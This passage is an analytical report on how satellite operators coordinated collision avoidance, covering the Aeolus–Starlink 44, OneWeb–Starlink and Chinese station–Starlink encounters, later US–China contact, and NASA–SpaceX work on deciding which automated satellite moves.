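When two working satellites approach each other, each operator needs to know what the other intends to do. Two early encounters with Starlink satellites ended safely but led to public arguments about this. In September 2019, ESA moved its science satellite Aeolus after SpaceX had stopped answering its messages. In April 2021, OneWeb, a rival satellite internet company, moved one of its satellites away from a Starlink satellite after SpaceX had switched off that satellite's automated avoidance.

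### Aeolus and Starlink 44

ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus flew only about 310 km up, and ESA had never had to move it to avoid a collision before the 2019 dispute. SpaceX was lowering Starlink 44, one of the first 60 Starlink satellites, to test how it would dispose of old satellites, and this brought it down to Aeolus's altitude.

The timeline below combines ESA's (2019) day-by-day account, a SpaceX statement printed by GeekWire, and an interview with Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, in Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*.

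| Date (2019, UTC) | Estimated Pc | Messages and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| About a week ahead | too low to act on | US military data shows a possible conjunction on September 2 |
| Wednesday, August 28 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | ESA contacts the Starlink team, which answers within a day that it has no plan to move |
| Thursday, August 29 | passes 10⁻⁴ in the evening | ESA prepares a maneuver and writes to SpaceX again, but gets no reply |
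| Sunday, September 1 | about 10⁻³ | ESA decides to move Aeolus and sends the commands |
| Monday, September 2, 10:14–10:18 | | Aeolus fires its thrusters three times to climb 350 m |
| 11:02 | | Predicted time of closest approach |
| About 11:30 | | Aeolus contacts the ground, and ESA learns that it is safe |

### How high the risk was

Published figures for the peak risk differ. ESA put it at around 1 in 1,000 when it made the decision on Sunday. SpaceX gave the US Air Force's last estimate as 1.69 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 590. In the same statement, SpaceX described this as "more than 1 in 10k", which is true but makes the risk sound much smaller. The two estimates are close by the standards of this field, and both are at least ten times the 1 in 10,000 threshold that ESA used and that SpaceX called the industry standard. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*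 instead gives the threshold for action as 1 in 1,000.

SpaceNews' *ESA spacecraft dodges potential collision with Starlink satellite* (2019) reported a much lower Pc, below one in a million, with a predicted miss of about 4 km. These figures came from SOCRATES, the public service that had listed the Iridium collision in 2009. They would have given ESA no reason to move, but SOCRATES relied on coarse public orbit data, while ESA worked from the military's warnings.

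A later study, *Risk Assessment of Recent High-Interest Conjunctions*, supports ESA's decision. Alfano, Oltrogge and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both orbits from the surveillance network's observations and concluded that the maneuver was warranted under ESA's threshold. Krag and another ESA specialist co-wrote the study, so it is not an outside review.

SpaceX later lowered its threshold to 10⁻⁵. Under that threshold, even the August 28 estimate, which both teams thought too low to act on, would have been high enough for a Starlink satellite to move.

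### An old answer and a missed page

ESA and SpaceX describe their first exchange differently. ESA wrote that SpaceX had no plan to take action, while SpaceX said that both teams had judged a maneuver unnecessary. Both descriptions are fair, since the estimated risk was then a fifth of the usual threshold. Early press coverage was harsher on SpaceX. According to the Associated Press's *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019), ESA dodged after SpaceX "said it wouldn't move its own spacecraft". The order of events is right, but when SpaceX gave that answer, the estimated risk was about 75 times lower than its final value. Another report, which The Space Review describes without naming, said SpaceX had refused to move.

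Communication failed after Thursday evening. SpaceX said that a bug in its on-call paging system had kept the Starlink operator from seeing later messages about the rising risk. The company said it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move if the operator had seen them. David Goldstein, a director at SpaceX, told a conference later that month that the long Labor Day weekend had also contributed.

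Starlink's avoidance software was not involved. Goldstein said SpaceX had disabled it on this satellite because the company then used it only in operational orbits. A 2021 Telegraph article, carried by the NZ Herald, reported that SpaceX shut the system off after the satellites came close, which conflicts with Goldstein's explanation.

The silence troubled ESA less than the headlines suggested. ESA had last heard that Starlink 44 would stay on its path, so it could plan around a predictable object. "We actually like it that way," Krag told Popular Science. "Only one needs to take action."

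This worked, but ESA was relying on an answer SpaceX had given several days earlier, under very different conditions. SpaceX said it might have moved its satellite if it had seen the new estimate. If its operator had found the messages late on Sunday and ordered a burn before reaching ESA, both satellites could have moved. A promise to hold course is safe to rely on only if it has an expiry time or a condition, such as "unless Pc passes 10⁻⁴", and the other side confirms it again when the condition changes.

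Krag said that no one was at fault. But Chris Johnson, a space law adviser at the Secure World Foundation, told Popular Science that the glitch explained SpaceX's silence but did not excuse it. He said future law should make operators monitor the risk estimates themselves instead of waiting for a message. In April 2021, ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, called the event a close call in which "coordination did not work very well", according to SpaceNews. He added that SpaceX had been very cooperative ever since.

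### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546

On March 25, 2021, OneWeb launched 36 satellites, which then climbed toward their working orbit. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was due to pass close to Starlink-1546, which was flying at about 450 km. The first row of the next timeline gives the initial military estimate, as OneWeb reported it. The other rows give SpaceX's account, from a fact sheet its policy director filed with the FCC on April 20 (Goldman, 2021).

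| Date (2021, UTC) | Messages and decisions |
|---|---|
| March 30 | The US military warns of a pass at about 60 m on April 3, with a 1.3% chance of collision |
| April 1, 18:26 | OneWeb emails SpaceX, which replies within minutes that its satellite can maneuver |
| April 2, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details. SpaceX explains that Starlink's threshold is 10⁻⁵ and that its satellites usually burn about 12 hours before closest approach |
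| April 2, 17:30 | In a call, SpaceX offers to command a maneuver by hand. Both companies agree to wait for the next CDM |
| April 2, 19:15 | No new military CDM has come. OneWeb decides to move its satellite and asks SpaceX to turn off the automated avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX does so and confirms it |
| April 2, 22:50 | OneWeb sends its plan and the screened path. After OneWeb has planned the burn, a new CDM puts Pc below the usual thresholds |
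| April 3, 11:27 | OneWeb-0178 maneuvers |
| April 3 | The satellites pass at 1,120 m according to the military, or 1,072 m according to the radar company LeoLabs |

OneWeb gave a different account of the start. Chris McLaughlin, its head of government affairs, told The Telegraph that OneWeb's engineers got no response at first and were then told not to worry. "Our engineers thought they had to be kidding," he said. SpaceX's chronology begins two days after the military's warning, so it does not rule out an earlier message from OneWeb that went unanswered.

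### How dangerous the encounter was

A 1.3% chance of collision is 130 times the common threshold and 1,300 times the one SpaceX used at the time. SpaceX told the FCC that this figure was wrong and that the valid CDMs gave a Pc between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. It attributed the difference to the covariance. According to SpaceX's fact sheet, OneWeb acknowledged in the first call that it knew its ephemerides understated the uncertainty in its satellites' positions. SpaceX therefore gave less weight to the warnings computed from them.

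The approximation Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²)) shows how much this can matter. Take a predicted miss d of 60 m and a combined radius R of 12 m, which is plausible because SpaceX treats each of its satellites as a sphere of 10 m radius:

- with σ = 55 m, Pc ≈ 0.0238 × 0.55 ≈ 1.3%
- with σ = 1,000 m, Pc ≈ 0.000072 × 1.00 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵

These inputs are illustrative, and the real covariance varied with direction. But the example shows that covariance alone can explain the gap between the two companies' figures. The lower figure is also diluted, so OneWeb's engineers had some reason to be uneasy when SpaceX told them the risk was low. SpaceX did have separate evidence, since LeoLabs' messages also showed a low Pc.

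SpaceX insisted that the event was neither urgent nor a close call. But its own estimate of Pc, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, was above the 10⁻⁵ threshold at which a Starlink satellite would normally move. If the estimate had stayed in that range until about 12 hours before the encounter, the software would have planned a burn. SpaceX's stronger evidence is that Pc had fallen below the threshold before OneWeb's satellite moved, and that Pc kept falling.

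SpaceX cited the final miss distance of more than a kilometer and a final Pc below 10⁻²⁰ as proof that the satellites had not nearly collided. Both figures came after OneWeb's burn, so on their own they cannot show how close the satellites would have come without it.

### Who asked for what

OneWeb gave the press two versions of why SpaceX turned off its automated avoidance system. According to SpaceNews, OneWeb's McLaughlin first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled it so that OneWeb could maneuver safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and so had switched the system off. SpaceX replied that it had offered to move its satellite and that OneWeb had asked it to turn the system off.

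On this point SpaceX's account is more convincing. It agrees with what McLaughlin first told The Verge and with his statement to The Telegraph that OneWeb's engineers "were not prepared to accept for them to go fully automated" because they did not know how the system worked. A company with that concern would naturally ask SpaceX to turn the software off.

OneWeb's decision to move early also makes sense. SpaceX wanted to wait for another CDM, and its satellite had time to do so. The encounter came after OneWeb's burn at 11:27 on April 3, so a Starlink burn would usually have taken place no earlier than 23:27 the night before, more than four hours after the second call. OneWeb needed longer to plan and coordinate a maneuver. If it had waited and the new data had been bad, it might have lost its own chance to move and had to depend on software it did not understand. When two operators have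 different commitment points, the slower one has to choose first, with poorer data, so it is more likely to make a maneuver that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Why switching automation off can be safer

Suppose OneWeb-0178 is predicted to pass 60 m above Starlink-1546, and OneWeb plans to raise it by another 300 m. Starlink's software is still using a CDM issued before that plan existed. Moving the Starlink satellite up or down would avoid the predicted conjunction, and the software selects a 350 m climb because that also suits the satellite's schedule. Either burn alone would have been safe, but together they leave the satellites 10 m apart. If SpaceX keeps its satellite on its published path, OneWeb can plan its burn around a path that will not change.

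The choice comes down to four cases:

| | Starlink holds its course | Starlink's software can still act |
|---|---|---|
| **OneWeb's burn works** | The satellites separate as planned | They may separate further, or the burns may cancel out |
| **OneWeb's burn fails** | The original risk remains unless someone notices in time | Starlink may still avoid the collision |

Holding course removes the danger in the upper right cell but also the protection in the lower right one. The remaining risk is roughly the chance that the other operator's burn fails times the Pc without a burn. If one burn in a hundred fails and Pc is 5 × 10⁻⁵, in the middle of SpaceX's range, the remaining risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷. With OneWeb's Pc estimate of 1.3%, it is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, still above the usual threshold. So by OneWeb's estimate, switching off Starlink's avoidance was safe enough only if OneWeb's burn was very reliable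 or someone was ready to step in if it failed.

If Aeolus's thrusters had failed, nobody could have stepped in. Aeolus finished its burns 44 minutes before the predicted encounter, but ESA first heard from it about half an hour after the encounter, too late to warn anyone. SpaceX's on-call operator was not receiving ESA's messages anyway. A safer arrangement would have the moving satellite burn early enough for its operator to confirm the result, and would set a time after which the other satellite is free to act again. Starlink's later time-domain arrangement with climbing and descending satellites sets such a time by making Starlink responsible again close to the encounter.

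### A default for Starlink, and no rule for everyone

In a call with the FCC on August 6, 2021, SpaceX explained how its satellites handle such encounters. Tesmanian's *SpaceX Discusses Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan With The Federal Communications Commission* quotes the presentation. By default, a maneuverable Starlink satellite takes responsibility for moving. If another operator prefers to move, SpaceX can command its satellite to "remain ballistic", without using its thrusters, until the encounter is over. The company said it chose this default because the industry had no standard automated method for deciding who moves.

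This default would have helped in 2019, when a missed page left ESA with no one at SpaceX to coordinate with. With the later threshold and the software active, Starlink 44 would probably have moved without anyone reading an email. But ESA would have had to know about the default, because its own burn could have conflicted with Starlink's. The OneWeb encounter shows why the exception needs a person who answers the phone. OneWeb's request took effect within one call, and SpaceX confirmed the shutdown, a step that was missing with Aeolus. The two companies had also settled a conjunction by talking in March 2020, but that time the Starlink satellite moved on its own.

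SpaceX adopted its default voluntarily, and the FCC declined to require it. In April 2021 the FCC (2021) was deciding whether SpaceX could lower more than 2,800 planned satellites to about 550 km. One operator asked it to make SpaceX responsible for avoidance maneuvers. The FCC refused because this "might suggest an absence of responsibility for other operators", and said it expected everyone to coordinate in good faith. Rivals had also complained that they knew too little about the automated system. The FCC found none of their concerns specific enough to investigate and recommended that the companies talk to each other. It did require half-yearly reports, the source of most public maneuver counts.

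That license decision also explains much of the public blame in the OneWeb case. On April 14, OneWeb met an FCC commissioner and proposed barring SpaceX from relying solely on its automated system. In its letter, quoted in *SpaceX and OneWeb satellites didn't have a close call in space*, SpaceX accused OneWeb of making misleading statements while trying to block what SpaceX called a safety upgrade. SpaceX had its own reason to describe the event calmly, since it wanted approval, and it used the same letter to ask the FCC to apply its debris rules to foreign-licensed competitors such as OneWeb. SpaceX also wrote that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb replied the next day that it had made no such offer and stood by its story, but called the exchange between the two engineering teams "outstanding".

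The engineers seem to have worked together reasonably well, but the dispute grew when lobbyists described their work to reporters and regulators. This is a safety problem because operators may share less if a competitor can quote an admitted flaw in their data, as SpaceX did with OneWeb's covariance. McLaughlin said that SpaceX had since offered to open up its algorithm to OneWeb.

### ESA's plan to automate the coordination

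ESA concluded from the Aeolus case that operators could not keep settling these encounters by email. Krag wanted a shared communication network and agreed movement plans, so that each operator would know in advance what the other would do. He also wanted better tracking, since two satellites can safely pass within 10 m if their operators know the positions to within 1 m. He hoped artificial intelligence could eventually run the whole process.

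The argument was mostly about future traffic. ESA's fleet had made 28 avoidance maneuvers in 2018, and debris accounted for about 90% of the agency's maneuvers. Matt Desch, the head of Iridium, was unimpressed by the publicity and wrote that his company moved a satellite about once a week without issuing a press release. Goldstein agreed with ESA that individual emails would not be enough for much larger fleets. Others doubted that fixed rules would solve the problem. Steph Earle, who led the US Federal Aviation Administration's space traffic program, preferred to let two operators find the most efficient solution, because a maneuver uses propellant and shortens a satellite's life.

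ESA had an adequate risk estimate and a prepared maneuver days before the possible collision with Aeolus, but it had no confirmation that SpaceX had read its message. Faster calculation alone would not have prevented this confusion. Any automated replacement for email has to confirm that messages have been read and define what each side may do when the other does not answer.

ESA began work on such a system in 2020, after a machine learning competition in late 2019 that used the agency's past warnings. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes the project, whose name stands for Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation. Its software assesses conjunctions, proposes maneuvers and connects the operators involved, and it may also help them negotiate with little human intervention. If an operator rejects the proposal, the system could pass the case to a mediation service. Regulators could use another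 part of the system to monitor whether operators follow any future rules. ESA describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since governments are unlikely to agree on rules that operators lack the technology to follow.

By August 2025, the ground-based prototype could issue alerts, generate maneuvers and support coordination, and ESA was preparing demonstrations in orbit. The project's contractor, GMV, is combining the separate tools into one platform. In July 2026, a conference paper by GMV engineer Gugeanu (2026), *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems*, still described the avoidance and coordination tools as a pilot.

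Mediation would have to be quick. On April 2, 2021, OneWeb agreed to wait, but an hour and 45 minutes later it decided to move its satellite.

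## China's 2021 complaint: a crewed station and a satellite whose next move was unknown

In April 2021, OneWeb's engineers could phone SpaceX and ask it not to maneuver its satellite. Later that year, China's new space station twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, apparently without any prior contact between the two sides. China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations reported both maneuvers to the Secretary-General in a formal diplomatic message, its *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021*.

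The station flew about 390 km up, far below Starlink's working orbits, but Starlink satellites pass through that altitude on their way up and on their way down. According to China, Starlink-1095 had been at about 555 km for over a year when it began to descend in May 2021. By June 24 it had reached about 382 km, where it stayed until the encounter a week later. China's more serious complaint was about the October encounter with Starlink-2305. It said the satellite was maneuvering continuously and that "the manoeuvre strategy was unknown and orbital errors were hard to be assessed", so it moved the station as a precaution.

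Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spaceflight, checked the account against public orbit data. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reprints his findings:

| | July 1, 2021 | October 21, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellite | 1095, descending for disposal | 2305, climbing |
| Station moved | 09:50 UTC | about 03:16 UTC |
| Predicted pass if it had not | about 13:15 UTC, at 1 km or less | about 22:00 UTC, within 1 km |
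| Starlink's own avoidance burn | apparently a small one, around the same time as the station's | none found |

If McDowell is right about July, both spacecraft maneuvered to avoid a collision, and one had astronauts aboard. OneWeb had asked SpaceX to switch off its avoidance software to prevent such a double maneuver. Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* (2022) notes that two such burns could bring the spacecraft closer together.

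The missing burn in October is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks. SpaceX had told OneWeb that its satellites usually burn about 12 hours before a predicted pass. The station moved nearly 19 hours before this one, so it may have removed the need for a burn before the satellite would normally have made one.

### The American reply

The United States replied in a *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. In the main points, quoted by The Space Review, the United States said that US Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. Neither encounter had met its "established emergency collision criteria", so it had sent no emergency notification. The US also knew of no attempt by China to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before the complaint.

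China disputed the last point. According to SpaceNews, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Chinese authorities had emailed the US side several times "after the incidents" and received no reply. The two governments' accounts conflict unless the emails were lost, but even by China's account they were sent too late to help the crew.

The governments also disagreed on what counted as an emergency. The spokesman said the US was in no position to set the threshold for an emergency alone, according to Zhao (2022) in China Daily. Neither government published a predicted miss distance or collision probability, and the US did not publish its criteria. Breaking Defense's *US rejects charge that Starlink satellites endangered China's space station* (2022) points out that the US had no national threshold for maneuvers and no rule on which of two working satellites should move.

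The Space Review compares McDowell's figures with the 4 by 50 by 50 km "pizza box" that NASA draws around the International Space Station (ISS). A pass within 1 km would fall well inside it. However, NASA uses the box to decide which objects need a closer look, and McDowell worked from two-line elements, whose errors can exceed a kilometer. His result confirms that the spacecraft came near each other and that the Chinese station moved, but it does not show how high the risk was.

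The American finding and the Chinese alarm could both have been reasonable. An analyst who doesn't know what a satellite will do next has to assume a large uncertainty in its future position. That uncertainty dilutes the Pc, making a low value weak evidence of safety. SpaceX knew its satellite's plan and could have had good reason to expect a safe miss. Space Command may have had the plan too, since SpaceX sends it trajectories for screening.

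### SpaceX's answer

SpaceX did not respond to Breaking Defense, but it had described the communication problem before China complained. At a conference in November 2021, SpaceX vice president Bill Gerstenmaier said the company checked for close approaches to both space stations. It could notify NASA easily, but not China. "We don't know exactly who to contact on the Chinese side," he said, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX passed its information to the US State Department, and Gerstenmaier did not know what happened to it after that.

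On February 22, 2022, SpaceX published a general account of its avoidance system. Astronomy reports that the company repeated the 10⁻⁵ threshold and said that Starlink takes responsibility for maneuvering by default. SpaceX added that a satellite can also "duck" by turning its solar panel edge-on to an approaching object, which cuts the chance of a collision by a factor of four to ten. When a collision with another maneuverable satellite is likely, SpaceX said it coordinates with that satellite's operator, which requires being able to reach the operator.

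McDowell welcomed the statement as SpaceX's most detailed so far, though "a couple years later than it could have been". He still wanted to know what distance the threshold corresponded to and how far the satellites stayed from the two stations.

### Articles V and VI of the Outer Space Treaty

China based its complaint on two articles of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement on what states may do in space. Article V obliges states to "immediately inform" other parties or the UN Secretary-General of any phenomena they discover in space that could endanger astronauts' life or health. Whatever the legal merit of China's note, it was filed five months after the July encounter and six weeks after the October one, too late to protect anyone from those two satellites.

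The duty also applies to any state that discovers a danger, so it would have applied to the United States if Space Command had found one. The treaty sets no probability or distance at which a close approach becomes a danger, so the US could answer that by its own criteria it had nothing to report.

Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and for ensuring that these activities comply with the treaty. It also requires states to authorize and continually supervise private operators, though China did not quote that sentence. Because states bear this responsibility, China addressed its complaint about SpaceX's satellites to governments. Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites* (2021) reported that on December 28, China's foreign ministry directly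 accused the US of ignoring its treaty obligations.

Article VI creates an awkward division of labor for automated fleets. SpaceX chooses the threshold and writes the software, but the US government has to answer for the result abroad. Samson (2026), in *Space Stability Is Strategic Stability*, adds that SpaceX, as a private company, is not a party to the international talks on new agreements. The FCC had also declined in April 2021 to require SpaceX to be the one that moves. China could say that the US was responsible for Starlink's conduct, but it could not point to an agreed clearance that Starlink had breached. The UN's space office has no formal role in mediating such disputes either. (Responsibility under Article VI is separate from liability for damage, which did not arise because nothing collided.)

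### A policy that only its owner can predict

SpaceX can predict the path of a climbing Starlink satellite because the satellite follows a master trajectory and the software departs from it only under set conditions. An observer on the ground sees a series of positions and has to guess what the thruster will do next.

The cost of guessing wrong grows quickly. Starlink satellites typically climb 4.7 km a day. If the observer expects the satellite to keep climbing and it stops, or the reverse, its position along the track will be off by about

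¾ · n · ȧ · t²

where n is the rate at which the satellite circles the Earth, about 98 radians per day, ȧ is the climb rate and t is the time since the change. That gives 86 km after 12 hours and 345 km after a day. The error in altitude is smaller, but it still reaches 4.7 km in a day, more than enough to turn a safe pass into a dangerous one.

General knowledge of SpaceX's rules would have helped China's controllers only a little. Even if they had known that Starlink satellites move by default at a Pc of 10⁻⁵, they would still have needed to know whether SpaceX's estimate had crossed that value, and when and in which direction the satellite would burn. If they expected it to move, their best choice was to keep the station on its course, but few controllers would risk that with a crew aboard and no confirmation.

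According to SpaceNews, the American tracking company COMSPOC found that Starlink satellites accounted for only about 7% of close approaches to the Chinese station. Most of the approaches involved debris, some of it from China's own 2007 anti-satellite weapon test. COMSPOC concluded that Starlink did not place an undue burden on the station's crew. But a count of close approaches does not reflect that a satellite under thrust, unlike debris, can change course after the station's controllers have planned their own burn.

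A Chinese commentary carried by Space Daily in 2026 made a broader complaint, arguing that every Starlink maneuver instantly invalidates the satellite's published orbit. This is true of two-line elements, which describe where a satellite has been heading, but not of an ephemeris that already includes the burn. Starlink's own *Space Safety Best Practices* advises operators to publish new ephemerides often, ideally after every contact with the ground. Another operator with a current ephemeris doesn't need to understand the software that produced it.

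China's station was hard to predict too. SpaceX's software could not account for a station burn that China had not announced, so in July each side may have been reacting to a path the other was about to leave.

### Planning to stay far away

In April 2022 SpaceX answered McDowell's question about the berth much more fully in *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*, which sets out a method for planning each satellite's climbs and descents so that it never comes near either station. The company promised both stations the right of way, "regardless of national origin". It is unclear how much of this SpaceX was already doing in 2021.

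New satellites wait in a parking orbit at about 350 km, below both stations. On the way to 550 km they have to cross the altitude of the Chinese station, about 380 km in SpaceX's examples, and then that of the ISS at 420 km. SpaceX draws an imaginary ellipsoid around each station and requires the planned path to stay outside it:

(R/5)² + (T/1000)² + (N/40)² > 1

R is the difference in height, T the distance ahead of or behind the station, and N the sideways distance, all in kilometers. The planners add a margin of several kilometers to R and N and hundreds of kilometers to T. The ellipsoid is so long because most of the error in a forecast made weeks ahead is in the station's arrival time at a given point.

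The satellite and the station usually orbit in different planes, so they can meet only near the two points where their paths cross. N is close to zero there, so only height and timing matter. A satellite due to cross 3 km above the station and 700 km ahead of it scores 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, which is inside the ellipsoid, so SpaceX has to plan a new path. At 900 km ahead, the satellite scores 1.17, which is outside, so it may keep its path.

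The satellite's climb helps keep the two apart. The satellite circles the Earth faster than the station when below it, at the same rate when level with it, and more slowly when above it. If the satellite, climbing 4.7 km a day, is 1,000 km ahead when it reaches the station's altitude, it will have overtaken the station about 1.7 days earlier, some 8 km below it, and will drop behind again about 1.7 days later, some 8 km above it. A slower climb would leave less height between them when they pass.

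This calculation treats both orbits as circles, but they are slightly oval, which can change the height difference by more than 12 km. SpaceX therefore uses a more detailed model for its actual plans. Likewise, Starlink-1095 had waited at an average altitude only 8 km below the Chinese station's, and those averages alone did not guarantee that the two would stay apart.

### Leaving early, leaving late

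The planners can shift the encounter only by changing when the satellite leaves its parking orbit. Each hour of change moves it by about one degree around the orbit. The ellipsoid spans 17 degrees, so keeping one satellite clear of one station can require a change of up to 17 hours. For a whole train of satellites and both stations, the change can reach a week. The climb to the Chinese station's altitude takes another week, so SpaceX has to plan several weeks ahead.

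Leaving late delays a satellite much more than leaving early. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of every orbit, faster at low altitudes, and SpaceX times each departure so that the satellite arrives in its assigned plane. A satellite that leaves a day early can wait at 420 km while its plane catches up, which delays its arrival by about 0.6 days. If it leaves a day late, its plane has turned too far. It then has to climb above its destination, to 560 km in SpaceX's example, and wait there for the planes to line up again, which adds about 22 days and uses about a tenth of the fuel for the climb.

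The method therefore depends on knowing the station's own plans. If a station raises its orbit by 1 km without notice, it falls behind its predicted position by about

3/2 × 98 × 1 km × 7 ≈ 1,030 km

over the following week, more than the ellipsoid allows for. SpaceX constantly compares its planned paths with the newest station data, and its software alerts the operators if a path enters the ellipsoid or its margins. They can then plan an earlier departure if there is time, or a late one if there is not. Once the satellites are climbing, the options are limited.

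NASA gives SpaceX a precise ISS ephemeris that includes planned burns, the same one SpaceX uses for its Dragon spacecraft. If a station's operator publishes no predictions, SpaceX uses two-line elements instead. China began publishing two-line elements daily for its station in February 2022, according to The Space Review, but they don't include future burns. SpaceX can therefore apply the same rule to both stations and still protect the Chinese one less reliably, a gap that only China can close by sharing its planned burns.

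Planned separation supplements the automated avoidance system:

| | Planned separation | Last-minute avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weeks ahead | Usually hours ahead |
| Test | Path stays outside the ellipsoid | Pc stays below the threshold (10⁻⁵ in 2022) |
| Who responds to a problem | Software alerts people, who plan a new path | Software plans and carries out a burn |
| What it needs from the station | Its planned burns for weeks to come | A reliable path for the next day or so |
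| Main cost | Days or weeks of delay | A small burn, and a changed path that others must learn about |

Planned separation greatly helps a crewed station because its controllers don't have to predict what Starlink's software will do at the last minute. In normal operation, the satellite never comes close enough for the software to act. People also have time to review the plan. But SpaceX says the method may not provide a large clearance in some cases, such as when a Starlink satellite is dead or strays from its path, or when the station's burn fails or is announced late. In such cases, the company wrote, there is "no substitute for real-time dialog".

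### Contact between the US and China in 2026

That dialog has improved slowly. The US military has long emailed its warnings to the Beijing Institute of Telecommunications and Tracking Technology, a Chinese military research unit that is China's official contact for collision avoidance. For years the unit rarely answered, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026). In April 2024, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that China had initiated contact with the command twice in about six months. He told reporters that he wanted a "regular path" for such exchanges, according to Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024).

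The civil agencies took longer. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* explains that US law restricts most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies. NASA's Alvin Drew described the old method of contact as "emails and dropboxes" in The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. NASA would ask China not to move its satellite while NASA moved its own, and often got no reply. In one case the Chinese satellite moved anyway, without causing harm.

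*CNSA Initiates First-Ever Collision Avoidance Call with NASA at IAC 2025* (Payne, 2025) reports that the China National Space Administration contacted NASA first on October 1, 2025. It had found a possible conjunction between two of the agencies' satellites, asked NASA not to maneuver its satellite, and offered to move its own. Drew said this had never happened before. The short message settled which spacecraft would move and which would stay on its path, a question that had been open in 2021.

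Breaking Defense reported that by February 2026 US agencies had agreed to use BITTT as their main channel, partly because messages from several American bodies had confused the Chinese side. In August 2025 the agencies also issued guidance to American companies on when and how to contact BITTT. A UN expert group on sharing tracking data, chaired by the United Arab Emirates, met in person for the first time in February 2026 and is due to report in 2028.

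Contact between companies is patchier. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company planning its own constellation, said in October 2025 that he knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. At the end of that year, SpaceX told the FCC that Chinese and Russian operators often shared neither ephemerides nor contact details, according to Alta Grove's *SpaceX 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months ending Nov 30*. That December, a newly launched Chinese satellite passed close to a Starlink satellite.

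An email to BITTT can settle which spacecraft moves if there are days to spare, but it is poorly suited to a climbing Starlink satellite, whose plan may become final only an hour before it fires its thrusters. The channel is also vulnerable to political disputes. China broke off military talks with the US in 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and resumed them only at the end of 2023. CNA's *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'* (2026) reported that the US Space Force confirmed in September 2026 that it had put weapons in orbit. In December, CBS News published *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Another break in military contact could close the channel that Washington now tells American satellite operators to use.

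## NASA's Starling and Starlink: two automated fleets agree on who moves

In October 2025, China's space agency had time to send NASA a message proposing to move its own satellite while NASA's held course. Two automated fleets may have only minutes to agree on which satellite moves. NASA and SpaceX designed a way for software to settle this and tested it with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that fly close to Starlink.

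### Four possible outcomes

Suppose satellites A and B are heading for a risky conjunction and both have working thrusters. Each can hold its course or move:

| | B holds its course | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its course** | The original risk remains | B resolves the conjunction |
| **A moves** | A resolves the conjunction | One burn is wasted, and the two may cancel out |

Both operators want exactly one satellite to move, but each would slightly prefer it to be the other operator's, since a burn uses fuel and interrupts service. Game theorists call this chicken, and nothing in the table determines who should give way. If each operator decides independently and moves with probability q, the chance that exactly one satellite moves is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

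Automation can make this worse. If two fleets work from the same warning and both have a Pc threshold of 10⁻⁴, both will move whenever Pc exceeds it. Different thresholds happen to prevent this in some cases. If one fleet's threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the other's is 10⁻⁴, only the more cautious fleet moves at a Pc of 10⁻⁵. But both still move when Pc exceeds 10⁻⁴, where the danger is greatest.

### How two sensible burns cancel out

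Suppose two satellites, A and B, are orbiting at an altitude of 550 km on paths that intersect at a right angle. A will reach the intersection 0.02 seconds before B. At 7.6 km per second, A will be 152 m past that point when B arrives, and the closest they come to each other is 152/√2, or about 107 m.

Both operators find this too close, and each decides to delay its own satellite by about half a second. A forward push of 3 cm per second, seven laps or about 11 hours earlier, is enough, because a higher orbit takes longer to complete. It is a natural choice for both of them, since it also makes up for height lost to drag. After a whole number of laps the satellite returns to the height at which it burned, so at the crossing point only its timing has changed. B then arrives after A by

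0.02 s − (delay of A) + (delay of B)

| Delay of A | Delay of B | B arrives after A by | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 s | 107 m |
| 0.50 s | 0 | −0.48 s | 2.6 km |
| 0 | 0.48 s | 0.50 s | 2.7 km |
| 0.50 s | 0.48 s | 0 | collision |

*Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) accounts for maneuvers in a similar way, treating each as a signed change in the satellites' separation along the track, so two maneuvers can add up or cancel out.

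Most double burns would do no harm, but the risk can still be high by the standards of this field. If the satellites have a combined radius of 10 m, and the two delays are unrelated and can leave them anywhere within 5 km of each other along the track, the chance of a collision is about 0.3%, nearly 30 times the usual threshold. This is a worst case, because satellites whose paths cross more than 10 m apart in height would miss regardless of timing.

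Hejduk and colleagues write that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not maneuver, so this was not a case of two operators maneuvering into each other. The accident is still a good reason to screen every planned burn.

### Blind between screenings

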